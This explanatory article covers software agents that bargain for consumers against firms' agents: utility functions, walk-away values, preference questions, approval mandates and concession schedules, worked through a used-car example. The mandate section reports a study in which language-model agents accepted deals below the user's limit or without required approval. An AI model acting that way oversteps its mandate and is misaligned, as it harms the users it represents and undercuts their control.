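# Software agents that negotiate for a consumer against a firm's agent: making concessions and judging offers

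## What a negotiation agent does for its user

In automated negotiation, programs called negotiation agents exchange offers on behalf of people or organisations until they reach a deal or give up. When a consumer (the user) is buying, one agent negotiates for the user and another, the firm's agent, negotiates for the seller. The user has a maximum price and the firm has a minimum, and neither side can see the other's limit. There is usually a deadline too. The user's agent should get the best deal that the firm will agree to before time runs out, and it should make no deal if every available one is worse than what the user can get elsewhere.

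People already pay human brokers for this sort of help with homes and insurance. In LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, Peyman Shahidi, a doctoral candidate at MIT, gives three reasons: a broker may cost less than doing the work yourself, know more, or have done the same transaction many more times. The last reason fits used cars well, since a dealer sells them every week and most people buy one every few years. Shahidi and his co-authors also distinguish agents that a shopping platform lends to its customers, which they compare to rented bowling shoes, from agents that customers bring with them. The platform has a motive to steer the agents it lends towards its own products, so an agent that bargains against a firm has to act for the user alone.

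### Taking turns

Two programs need shared rules to bargain, usually the alternating offers protocol. The parties take turns, and on its turn a party may accept the last offer, make a counteroffer or walk away. *An Autonomous Negotiating Agent Framework with Reinforcement Learning Based Strategies* (Sengupta, Mohammad and Nakadai, 2021) uses a version in which the session ends when the two sides agree, one of them walks away, or they reach a deadline, which can be a number of rounds or an amount of clock time.

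Sengupta and colleagues also assume that nothing in one session affects the next. This is reasonable for a used-car purchase, where the buyer may never deal with the seller again, but much less so for a yearly negotiation with an internet provider, which can look up how quickly the customer gave in last time.

In its basic form, the protocol carries no words, so an agent has to infer everything about the other side from the offers it receives and when they arrive. The protocol also assumes that an accepted offer is binding, but real firms do not always treat it that way. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer*, describes a car dealer that revoked its AI chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good.

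### A used car

Suppose a dealer lists a used car at 10,000 dollars and the buyer would like to get it for 8,000. The 8,000 is the target, the best deal the agent aims for, and the agent opens near it. Another seller has an equally good car for 9,600. That car is the buyer's outside option, meaning what the buyer gets if this negotiation fails. It sets the walk-away price at 9,600, since the buyer should not pay this dealer more than an equally good car costs elsewhere. The dealer also has a hidden limit of 8,800, below which it will not sell.

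Time *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, in steps of 0.1. At each step, the dealer's agent moves first and the buyer's agent replies.

Most negotiation agents calculate with utility instead of dollars. Utility is a number, usually from 0 to 1, for how good a deal is to one party. For this buyer:

utility = (10,000 − price) / 2,000

The list price scores 0, the target price scores 1, and every 200 dollars off the list price adds 0.1. If price is the only term being negotiated, this is just a change of units. The score becomes useful when a deal has other terms, because the agent can use a single number to compare a cheaper car without a warranty to a more expensive one with two years of cover.

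The reservation value is the utility of the outside option, and the agent should accept no deal below it. Here it is (10,000 − 9,600) / 2,000, or 0.2, because the buyer can still buy the other car for 9,600 if the negotiation fails. An agent that accepted any deal with a utility above 0 would pay 9,900 for a car that costs 9,600 elsewhere.

| Price | What it is | Buyer's utility | Buyer's saving against the other car | Dealer's gain over its floor |
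|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | List price | 0 | −400 | 1,200 |
| 9,600 | Buyer's walk-away price | 0.2 | 0 | 800 |
| 9,200 | Midpoint between the two limits | 0.4 | 400 | 400 |
| 8,800 | Dealer's hidden floor | 0.6 | 800 | 0 |
| 8,000 | Buyer's target | 1 | 1,600 | −800 |

No agent has this whole table. The buyer's agent has the list price, the target and the walk-away price, but not the dealer's floor of 8,800, so it cannot determine that its target is out of reach. Opening near 8,000 is still sensible, because opening at 9,000 would give up every price between 8,800 and 9,000 before the dealer had conceded anything.

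### Which deals are possible, and which are good

Both sides gain from any price between 8,800 and 9,600 dollars. The agents negotiate over how to divide that 800-dollar difference, and neither side gets any of it if they fail to agree. Sometimes there is no such range. If the other seller cut its price to 8,700, no price would suit both parties, and an agent would be right to walk away.

A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other possible deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. When price is the only issue, every price is efficient, since each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the dealer loses. With more issues, many deals are inefficient. Suppose the dealer could add a set of winter tyres that cost it 100 dollars and are worth 300 to the buyer. A deal at 9,200 dollars without the tyres is then inefficient, because both parties would do better at 9,400 with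 them. The buyer would pay 200 more for something worth 300, and the dealer would take in 200 more and spend 100, so each would be 100 dollars better off.

Finding such trades gets harder as the number of issues grows. Sengupta and colleagues define the set of possible outcomes as every combination of values across the issues, so three delivery dates, four warranties and twenty prices make 240 packages. Each side can rank all 240 but doesn't know the other's ranking.

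Pareto efficiency does not settle how to split the gains. For that, researchers often use the Nash product, after the mathematician John Nash, who proposed the idea in 1950. Take each party's utility from a deal, subtract that party's reservation value, and multiply the two results:

Nash product = (buyer's utility − buyer's reservation value) × (dealer's utility − dealer's reservation value)

The Nash solution is the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. For the car, one can count the gains in dollars, which changes the size of the product but not the price at which it peaks. At 9,000, the buyer gains 600 and the dealer 200, for a product of 120,000. At 9,200, each gains 400, and the product reaches its maximum of 160,000. At 8,800 or 9,600, one side gains nothing, so the product is zero.

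The Nash solution depends on the outside options. If the other seller dropped its price from 9,600 to 9,400, the buyer's reservation value would rise to 0.3 and the Nash solution would fall to 9,100. On this measure, a better alternative benefits the buyer even if the buyer never takes it.

A user who could have the car for 8,850 has no reason to aim for an even split at 9,200, and the user's agent could not calculate that split without knowing the dealer's floor. The Nash product is mostly a measure for researchers who can see both sides' numbers and want to judge how well the two agents did together. An agent can also use a rough estimate of it to find packages that the other side has some reason to accept.

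### Three decisions in every turn

Suppose that partway through, the dealer's agent asks for $9,500. That price has a utility of 0.25 for the buyer, slightly better than walking away. The buyer's agent has to decide whether to accept and, if not, what to counteroffer. Both decisions depend on a guess about the dealer's floor, the lowest price the dealer would accept. If the floor were $9,450, $9,500 would be nearly the best price available. But the floor is $8,800, so an agent that accepts may be giving up as much as $700.

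Tim Baarslag and colleagues gave each of these decisions its own module in a design they called the BOA architecture, short for bidding, opponent model and acceptance. The bidding strategy picks the agent's next offer and includes a concession schedule, which sets how much the agent demands at each moment. The opponent model is a running estimate of what the other side wants or will accept. The acceptance condition determines whether the agent accepts an incoming offer.

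Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt existing competition agents in this form and then recombined the parts, so that one agent's bidding strategy could run with another's acceptance condition. Without that step it is hard to tell why an agent does well, because a high score may come from good offers or from ordinary offers combined with a good acceptance condition.

Others have since worked on one part at a time. According to Sengupta and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues kept the BOA design and trained only the bidding strategy, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Sengupta and colleagues likewise trained bidding strategies and took their acceptance condition from earlier research. They replaced the usual opponent model, which estimates such things as the other side's utility function or deadline, with a classifier that compares the opponent's offers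 with the behaviour of agents encountered in training. The agent then switches to a strategy that worked against the closest match, or blends several strategies.

In that training, the agent's reward was the utility of the deal if it reached agreement and −1 if it did not. It could never propose a deal at or below its reservation value, which kept it from making absurd offers. But the penalty for failure was the same whether the user had a good alternative or none, so this kind of training pushes an agent towards reaching agreement. For the car buyer, the true value of failure is 0.2.

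The modules partly depend on each other. A common acceptance condition compares the incoming offer with the one the agent is about to make, so changing the bidding strategy also changes which offers the agent accepts.

### From Kasbah to language models

Negotiation agents were intended for consumers almost from the start. In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of MIT presented Kasbah, an online marketplace where people created agents to buy and sell goods for them. A seller gave the agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline, and chose how fast the asking price should fall in between. A buyer's agent worked the same way, except that it raised its offer over time. The agents made no serious attempt to model each other.

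Two years later Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings introduced the field's standard formulas for deciding how much an agent concedes, based on the time left, the resources left or the other side's behaviour. Researchers still use agents built on the time-based formulas as ordinary opponents in experiments.

Researchers lacked a common test for negotiation agents until the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run every year since 2010. Its stated aims include strategies for bidding, accepting and opponent modelling, the same division that Baarslag and colleagues used. The 2026 competition, which ended in Bremen in August, had three leagues: one for agents that negotiate with each other, one for agents that manage factories in a simulated supply chain, and one for agents that bargain with people. In the third league, agents and people exchange text as well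 as offers under the alternating offers protocol. The organisers plan a fourth league for 2027, in which an agent and a human bargain as a team against a third party. Sengupta and colleagues credit the competition with significant improvements in strategy but note that no single strategy is best in all settings.

Researchers began using large language models as negotiators in about 2023. That year, Yao Fu and colleagues had two models haggle in English as buyer and seller, while a third coached one of them between rounds. Earlier agents needed someone to specify a utility function and a concession rule. A language-model agent can start from an instruction such as "try to get it under 9,000", which is far easier for a consumer to supply. However, one model may produce the offer, the guess about the dealer and the decision to accept in a single reply, which makes it harder to tell which of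 them went wrong. The instruction alone also does not guarantee that the agent will keep to the limit.

### What consumers can use in late 2026

As of December 2026, consumers can use agents to shop on some large retail sites but not others. These agents mostly either buy at the posted price or don't buy.

The two largest American retailers have taken opposite positions on outside shopping agents, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Meta launched a shopping agent called Muse on 8 September, and Amazon started blocking it twelve days later. Walmart announced on 21 October that it would let outside agents shop for its customers (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). Customers give an agent its own profile inside their Walmart account, and either approve its purchases or let it buy within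 a spending limit they choose (James, *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*, 2026).

Rules vary by site elsewhere. eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review, but the company says it has no blanket ban and permits some search and navigation by agents, according to *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* (Apetrei, 2026). CNBC surveyed other retailers in late November, and Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) quotes its article at length.

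| Company | Policy towards outside agents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Admits approved agents, with purchase approval or a spending limit | International Business Times; James |
| Shopify | Has opened its catalogue of a billion listings to shoppers' agents | Apetrei |
| Target | Lets agents browse in some cases and blocks them in others, sometimes by accident | Apetrei; Slashdot |
| Coach, Gap | Let agents browse but not check out | Slashdot |
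| eBay | Prohibits orders without human review | Apetrei |
| Kohl's, United Airlines | Block or limit agents | Slashdot |
| Amazon | Blocks both browsing and buying | Apetrei |

When Amazon shut Muse out, it cited security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). According to Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, retailers like Amazon also have a commercial motive to keep human visitors, whose attention they can sell to advertisers and whom they can talk into add-on purchases. The two explanations are compatible. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company expects to work with outside agents over time, given the right "value exchange".

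American law has not yet settled whether a shop may keep such agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A federal appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judges held that, under the anti-hacking statutes, the user accessed Amazon's computers with the agent as a tool, because the agent's traffic passed through the user's own machine. Amazon can still argue that agents breach its terms of service. Courts might also be less favorable to an agent that contacts a shop's servers directly.

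A shop that blocks the agent can affect bargaining even if it never haggles, because its price may be the user's outside option. If the 9,600-dollar car were advertised on a site closed to the agent, the buyer would have to find it themselves, or the agent would negotiate with the wrong walk-away price.

Walmart's spending limit resembles a walk-away price. The retailer can hold it without harm to the user when prices are fixed, but in a negotiation, if the limit were stored in an account the seller runs, the seller would know how much the user is willing to pay.

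Few people use these agents so far. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value (CNBC, reproduced by Slashdot). *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. Their caution has some basis. Visa instructed 22 agents to shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. In more than half of the failures, the agent bought something that did not meet the shopper's stated requirements. The agents made these errors at posted prices, without a seller negotiating against them. Some retailers have added terms that disclaim liability when an agent's purchase goes wrong.

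Bargaining between a car buyer's agent and a dealer's agent is still only a forecast. Yossi Levi, founder of the industry outlet Car Dealership Guy, expects it by 2029, according to Cerca News' *AI Agents Could Begin Negotiating Car Purchases With Each Other* (2026), which gives little evidence for the date. Jiaxin Pei has studied language-model agents bargaining on both sides of consumer sales. When asked whether he would let one negotiate his next car purchase, he answered "Not at all," according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). That was in June 2025, and models have improved a good deal since then.

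## Turning the user's wishes into a utility function and a walk-away value

A buyer might tell an agent, "I want it cheap, I'd feel better with a warranty, and I don't much mind when it comes." The agent has to turn this into numbers before it can bargain, including how much extra to pay for a warranty and the point at which the user would do better elsewhere.

Some language-model agents work from instructions that are less precise than a utility function. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes car-trading agents whose instructions label terms as critical, important or flexible. These labels rank the terms but don't give their relative values. If price is labeled critical and the warranty important, an agent can't determine from the labels alone whether to pay 600 dollars for two years of cover. Other systems start with a conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the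 model Claude interviewed people about their asking prices and negotiating style.

### A weighted sum

Most negotiation agents use a linear additive utility function. The agent scores each issue from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that issue matters, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. For this buyer:

utility = 0.6 × price score + 0.3 × warranty score + 0.1 × delivery score

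| Issue | Weight | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Worth of going from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.6 | 10,000 dollars | 8,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
| Warranty | 0.3 | None | Two years | 1,000 dollars |
| Delivery | 0.1 | In a month | This week | About 333 dollars |

Suppose the dealer would sell the car for 9,200 dollars with a two-year warranty and delivery in a month, or for 8,800 dollars with no warranty and delivery this week. The first deal scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.54. The second scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.46, so this buyer should take the first deal even though it costs 400 dollars more.

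The last column of the table follows from the weights. A price cut of 2,000 dollars adds 0.6 to the utility, so a warranty that adds 0.3 is worth 1,000 dollars. Few users could choose a weight of 0.3, but most could say whether they would pay 1,000 dollars for the warranty.

The weights also depend on the range of each scale. If the price scale ran from 8,000 to 12,000 dollars and the weights stayed the same, the agent would value the warranty at 2,000 dollars, even though what the user wants hadn't changed. So an agent can't get its weights by asking "How important is price, out of ten?"

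### When the sum goes wrong

Adding up the scores assumes that the value of each term doesn't depend on the others. Suppose the dealer also offers a loan car during warranty repairs. The loan car is worth nothing without a warranty, but an additive function would give it the same points either way, so the agent might pay for it in a deal with no warranty. If there are only a few such links, the designer can merge the warranty and the loan car into a single issue with three options: no warranty, a warranty, and a warranty with a loan car.

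Merging becomes impractical when many terms interact. Sánchez-Anguix, Valero and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains*, point out that the utility function can then have several peaks, so an agent that improves a deal one term at a time may stop at a mediocre one. The agent can't always check every deal either, since ten terms with ten values each make ten billion deals. Before bargaining starts, their agent collects good and varied deals using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates. For a used-car deal with three or four terms, a weighted sum is usually close enough.

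### Where the walk-away value comes from

To find the reservation value, the agent scores the user's outside option like any other deal. Suppose the rival car at 9,600 dollars comes with no warranty and a month's wait. It scores 0.2 on price and zero on warranty and delivery time, so the reservation value is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. The reservation value was 0.2 when price was the only issue. It is lower now because price has a weight of only 0.6, although the car itself is no worse.

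When a negotiation covers more than price, the highest price the buyer should accept depends on the other terms. At the list price of 10,000 dollars with a two-year warranty, this dealer's car scores 0.3, well above the walk-away value of 0.12. The buyer would pay 400 dollars more than for the rival car and get a warranty worth 1,000 dollars. An agent with a fixed price cap of 9,600 dollars would refuse that deal.

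People asked for their limit often give some other number, such as their budget, their bank balance or the price they hope for. Take deals without a warranty, where the right limit is 9,600:

- **A budget of 10,000 dollars.** The agent may pay up to 400 dollars more than the rival car costs.
- **A bank balance of 14,000 dollars.** This limit never binds, because the dealer is asking only 10,000.
- **A hoped-for price of 8,700 dollars.** The dealer will not go below 8,800, so the agent rejects every deal the dealer could make. The user then buys the rival car for 9,600, having missed a saving of up to 800 dollars.

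The price the user hopes for should set the agent's target, not its walk-away price. A budget affects the walk-away price when it is lower than the cost of the alternative. A buyer with only 9,300 dollars can't afford the rival car, so the alternative becomes keeping the old car or going without, and the user has to decide above what price buying would be worse than that. The walk-away price also needs updating if the rival car sells during the negotiation.

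A wrong limit is hard to notice afterwards because the deal is judged against that same limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language-model negotiators, scores a buyer's deal as the buyer's limit (the reservation price) minus the price paid, with zero for no deal. If the user's real limit is $9,600, paying $9,900 is a loss of $300, but if the user entered $10,000 by mistake, the purchase is scored as a gain of $100. Language models may also bargain less hard when they have a larger budget.

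### Learning preferences from comparisons

*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) distinguishes value queries, which ask for the utility of a deal, from comparison queries, which ask which of two deals is better. Comparisons are much easier to answer. If the buyer prefers the car at 9,200 dollars with a two-year warranty to the same car at 8,800 without one, the warranty is worth more than 400 dollars to them. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights.

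A few well-chosen comparisons go a long way. Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, worked out a sequence in which every answer halves the set of weights still possible, for up to one question fewer than the number of issues. Each question pits the best value of some issues against the best value of others, with everything else at its worst. For the car, two questions are enough to rule out three-quarters of the possible weights:

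1. Would you rather have the car at 8,000 dollars with no warranty, or at 10,000 with a two-year warranty, if both arrive in a month? This buyer chooses the first, so price outweighs the warranty.
2. Would you rather have it at 8,000 dollars with no warranty in a month, or at 10,000 with a two-year warranty this week? The buyer again chooses the first, so price outweighs the warranty and delivery together.

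The agent now knows that price has a weight of at least 0.5, but not whether the warranty matters more than delivery. No other method can guarantee a larger reduction. In simulations with three issues, two random, non-redundant questions failed to beat that guarantee about 77% of the time. The method assumes that people answer truthfully and consistently, but real users sometimes contradict themselves. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes earlier work by Bertsimas and O'Hair that chooses the next question while allowing for a limited number of wrong answers.

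The 2019 ANAC competition tested whether agents could bargain well from comparisons alone. The organisers started from scenarios with a complete additive utility function, hid the function, and gave each agent only a ranking of some of the possible deals (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*). The agents negotiated using their best guess at the function, and the organisers scored each deal with the hidden function. Every agent met every other agent five times in each scenario.

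AgentGG won with an average utility of 0.76, while the weakest of the 21 entrants averaged 0.32. The top agents estimated their users' preferences in different ways. AgentGG used frequency statistics, and third-placed SAGA used a genetic algorithm to find a utility function that reproduced the ranking. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that a partial ranking can provide enough information about the true function to bargain well. But a high score could come from good guesses about the user, good bargaining, or both. The conditions were also favourable, since the hidden function really was additive and the rankings contained no mistakes.

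### When another question is worth asking

The next year's competition let agents ask for more of the ranking during the negotiation, at a cost in utility of 0.01 or 0.001 per question. Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023), in *AhBuNe Agent*, describe the winner, which never spent more than 0.05 on questions in a session, and give the results for the five finalists:

| Agent | Utility before question costs | Cost of questions | Final score |
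|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.6623 | 0.0070 | 0.6554 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.6484 | 0 | 0.6484 |
| Shine Agent | 0.6591 | 0.0187 | 0.6404 |
| AgentKT | 0.6640 | 0.0304 | 0.6336 |
| ANGELparty | 0.6096 | 0 | 0.6096 |

AgentKT got the best deals but came fourth because it asked a fixed number of questions, however much information it already had. It took the user's best deal, worsened one issue at a time, and asked where each result belonged in the ranking. It treated the issue that lowered the deal's rank most as the most important. A preset formula then turned that order into weights, which for three issues are always 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. For the car buyer, whose true weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent would value the warranty at 1,333 dollars instead of 1,000 and could overpay for it by up to 333 dollars.

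Two of the five finalists asked the user nothing. In *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021), who built AgentKT, infer that the initial rankings already held enough information, but add that this would not generally be true. The agents started with a ranking of 10 to 75 deals, and hardly any car buyer would rank 50 offers before bargaining.

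A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does. Suppose the dealer offers the car at 10,000 dollars with a two-year warranty, and the agent estimates that the warranty is equally likely to be worth 1,000 dollars or 200 to this user. The deal is then either 600 dollars better than the rival car or 200 worse. If the agent accepts without asking, the user gains 200 dollars on average. If it asks first, it can accept the deal when the warranty is worth 1,000 dollars and buy the rival car otherwise, for an average gain of 300. Asking therefore adds 100 dollars to the average gain, so the agent should ask if avoiding the interruption is worth less than that to the user.

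*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) extends this reasoning to offers that the other side may refuse. In its example, one deal has a known utility of 0.7, and another could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The agent plans to propose the uncertain deal first, because its average is 0.75, and the known deal if the first is refused. It could ask the user whether the uncertain deal is worth more than 0.75. If the user says no, that deal's average falls to 0.625, and the agent should propose the known deal first. If the other side has an 80% chance of accepting each deal, asking raises the expected utility from 0.712 to 0.736, so the question is worth 0.024. If the known deal were worth only 0.6, neither answer would change the order, so the question would be worth nothing.

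In experiments on three negotiation scenarios, the agent did better than agents that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty about the user. It also significantly outperformed an agent that asked nothing, as long as the penalty for each question was below 6% of the maximum utility. The simulated users always answered truthfully. The penalty for interrupting a user, which the experimenters set themselves, would be harder to determine in practice.

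Two years earlier, Baarslag and Gerding had studied which deal an agent should ask the user about first, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*. Suppose the seller will accept either of two software offers, one worth anywhere from 0 to 1 to the user and the other between 0.4 and 0.6. Both average 0.5, but the agent should ask about the riskier one first. If the user values it highly, the agent can take it and stop asking. Otherwise, the other offer is still available. Their agent also never proposes or accepts a deal whose utility the user hasn't confirmed, because such a deal might be worse than no agreement. That rule is too strict for a price the agent can easily score, but it makes sense for an unfamiliar term in a deal close to the walk-away value.

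### The mandate

The user also has to decide how much the agent may settle alone. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested language-model agents with a mandate that had two thresholds, one above which the agent could accept by itself and one below which it could never accept. Between the two, it had to ask. For the car buyer, the mandate could look like this:

| Utility of the deal | Example without a warranty, delivered in a month | What the agent may do |
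|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | 9,000 dollars or less | Accept alone |
| From 0.12 up to 0.3 | Above 9,000, up to 9,600 | Ask the user first |
| Below 0.12 | Above 9,600 | Refuse |

Some of the mandates also required consent before the agent shared certain documents, and in 30% of situations the simulated user tightened the limit partway through. Across 17 open-weight models, the agents agreed to deals below the user's limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, depending on the model. They accepted a deal or shared a document without the required approval in 2% to 23%. Of the agreements reached after a limit had tightened, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. A carefully written rule-based agent made none of these errors. The language models were fairly small and ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better. Even so, ordinary code should enforce the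 thresholds. When Liu added such a check to one model, nearly all the unauthorised agreements disappeared.

If the ask-first band is too wide, the user gets too many requests. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* notes that people sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts, and describes a feature of its coding tool that shows the user a whole plan to approve at the start. A shopper could likewise approve the mandate once and then see only the deals in the middle band. Sánchez-Anguix and colleagues go further in their example of a trade fair, where the agents' deals are only recommendations and the buyer confirms them in person at the booth. That protects the buyer, but the seller isn't bound either and may reopen the price.

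Before the agent starts, it can check its numbers by showing the user pairs of deals. The car buyer's function gives 0.3 to both the car without a warranty at $9,000 and the car with a two-year warranty at $10,000, so the buyer should find it hard to choose between them. If they pick the cheaper car at once, the warranty's weight is too high, and the agent can try $9,500 with the warranty next.

The walk-away price needs a separate check, such as asking the buyer to choose between this car at 9,700 dollars and the rival at 9,600 on the same terms. A buyer who picks this car anyway may trust the dealer more or like the colour better. In that case, the utility function has left out something the buyer values, and the walk-away price for this car should be higher than 9,600.

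## Deciding how fast to concede

The car buyer's agent has a target of 8,000 dollars and a walk-away price of 9,600, which determine where it opens and where it stops. It also needs a concession schedule for the offers in between. If it raises its offer too quickly, it pays more than it had to, and if it holds out too long, the dealer may sell the car to somebody else. This example again assumes that price is the only issue, so 9,600 is the limit for every deal.

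In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (1998), Faratin, Sierra and Jennings divide the standard formulas for deciding how fast to concede, which they call tactics, into time-dependent, imitative and resource-dependent families.

### Schedules that follow the clock

For the car buyer, the time-dependent formula is:

offer = 8,000 + 1,600 × t^(1/β)

The 1,600 is the difference between the target and the walk-away price, and *t* runs from 0 to 1 as before. Whatever β (beta) is, the agent opens at 8,000 and reaches 9,600 at the deadline. If β is 1, it raises its offer by the same amount at every step. If β is below 1, it hardly moves until the deadline is close. Researchers call this a Boulware schedule, after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making unions one offer and sticking to it. If β is above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early and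 is called a conceder.

| Time | Boulware (β = 0.2) | Linear (β = 1) | Conceder (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.1 | 8,000 | 8,160 | 9,010 |
| 0.5 | 8,050 | 8,800 | 9,393 |
| 0.9 | 8,945 | 9,440 | 9,567 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 9,600 | 9,600 |

The conceder gives up $1,010 of its $1,600 in the first tenth of the time, while the Boulware agent still has $655 left to give up in the last tenth.

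Faratin and colleagues also let the designer choose how far into its range the agent opens, and they give an exponential curve as an alternative. At low values of β, an agent using the exponential curve holds out longer. Suppose the agent opens a tenth of the way into its range, at 8,160, with β at 0.2. At *t* = 0.9 it would offer 9,010 on the ordinary curve and only 8,374 on the exponential one.

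### Three schedules against one dealer

Suppose the dealer's agent lowers its price steadily, asking 10,000 − 1,200*t*, so that it reaches its floor of 8,800 at the deadline. Each side accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the one it would make next. As before, the dealer's agent moves first.

With the linear schedule, the agents reach a deal at *t* = 0.7. The dealer's agent asks for 9,160, but the buyer's agent was about to offer 9,120, so it refuses and makes that offer. The dealer's agent accepts because it would have asked for 9,040 next. The conceder reaches a deal sooner but pays more. At *t* = 0.5 it offers 9,393, and the dealer's agent accepts because it was about to ask for 9,280. The Boulware agent waits until *t* = 0.9, when the dealer's price drops to 8,920, and accepts because it was about to offer 8,945.

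The last column of the table shows the outcome when the dealer also waits to concede, using its own Boulware schedule with β = 0.2.

| Buyer's schedule | Price from the steady dealer | Time of deal | Saving against the other car | Price from the waiting dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | 8,920 | 0.9 | 680 | 8,945 |
| Linear | 9,120 | 0.7 | 480 | 9,291 |
| Conceder | 9,393 | 0.5 | 207 | 9,530 |

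Conceding late helps against both dealers, which suggests waiting even longer. An agent could offer 8,000 at every step and be ready to pay 9,600 only at the end. *AAPPeC* (2015), a design for agents that represent consumers in online commerce, calls this "sit-and-wait". It cites a 2008 proof by Bo and colleagues that this is the best time-dependent strategy, whatever the other side does, if the thing being negotiated keeps its value over time. Against the steady dealer, whose agent asks for 8,800 at *t* = 1, the buyer's agent accepts and the buyer saves the full 800 dollars.

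But that result also depends on the order of moves. If both sides waited and the buyer's agent had to move first at each step, it would offer 9,600 at the deadline, the dealer would accept, and the buyer would save nothing. An agent should therefore check which side has the last turn before it plans to wait until then.

### What waiting can cost

In the example, the car stays available, both sides share a known deadline, and delay costs nothing. Real negotiations rarely offer all three.

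Suppose another customer might buy the car between *t* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.9. The linear agent already has its 480-dollar saving by then. At *t* = 0.8, the Boulware agent is offering 8,524 dollars and the dealer is asking for 9,040, so the agent has no deal and saves nothing if the car is sold to someone else. It would save 680 dollars if the car stayed available, so waiting is better only if the chance of losing the car is below about 29%. An unknown deadline creates the same problem, because the dealer's agent might stop negotiating at *t* = 0.8.

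Delay can also make a deal less valuable. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) treats deadlines and discount factors as separate kinds of time pressure. With a discount factor, the value that the two sides are dividing shrinks every round, so an agent loses by waiting even if it is sure to reach a deal eventually.

If a saving loses 5% of its value to the car buyer with each step, the three deals with the steady dealer are worth 429 dollars for Boulware, 335 for linear and 160 for the conceder, so Boulware is still best. If it loses 20%, they are worth 91, 101 and 68, and linear is best. Linear overtakes Boulware at about 16% a step, which is a heavy penalty for most car buyers, though perhaps not for someone whose old car has just broken down.

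When the other side concedes on a fixed schedule, the best time to settle depends only on how fast it concedes and how fast the gains from a deal shrink. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains this for agents trained against such time-dependent opponents. In practice, the buyer's agent would have to estimate the dealer's schedule from a few offers.

Faratin and colleagues expected the most patient tactics, known as Boulware, to do best when there was plenty of time. They tested this in simulations in which a buyer and a seller bargained over price in 200 random settings. Some deal was always possible, each side had its own deadline, and a failed negotiation scored zero. Linear agents, which conceded at a steady rate, did best. The Boulware agents got very good prices when they closed a deal, but they closed far fewer deals than the others, which lowered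 their average score. The Boulware agents were very rigid, and versions that conceded more evenly did better.

With short deadlines, linear schedules still did best, and conceders overtook the Boulware agents. Conceders also beat Boulware agents under long deadlines when the experimenters charged a fee for every message, because the Boulware agents sent the most messages.

The car example and the simulations therefore support different conclusions about patience. The dealer in the car example always concedes in time, whereas the simulated opponents included other Boulware agents and some that left early. The benefit of patience depends on the mix of opponents, and the consumer's agent may have little evidence about that mix when it first meets a dealer's software.

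In the simulations, sellers with a long deadline earned more when they opened near the top of their range than when they opened near their limit, although rigid agents that opened ambitiously also lost more deals.

### Copying the other side

An imitative tactic ties the agent's concessions to the dealer's. The best-known version is relative tit-for-tat, which matches concessions in percentage terms:

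next offer = own last offer × (dealer's previous price / dealer's latest price)

If the dealer cuts its price from $10,000 to $9,800, the buyer's agent raises its offer from $8,000 to $8,000 × 10,000 / 9,800, or about $8,163. It always stays within its range of $8,000 to $9,600. The buyer gives up $163 in return for $200, because nearly the same percentage applies to a smaller number. Faratin and colleagues found this effect unintentionally. Their buyers did better than their sellers with every tactic, and the gap narrowed when they removed the imitators from the experiment.

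Another version matches the dealer's concession in dollars, so the buyer would offer $8,200, plus or minus a small random amount meant to keep the two agents from getting stuck. A third version averages the dealer's concessions over several recent offers, so one unusual offer has less effect on the buyer's response.

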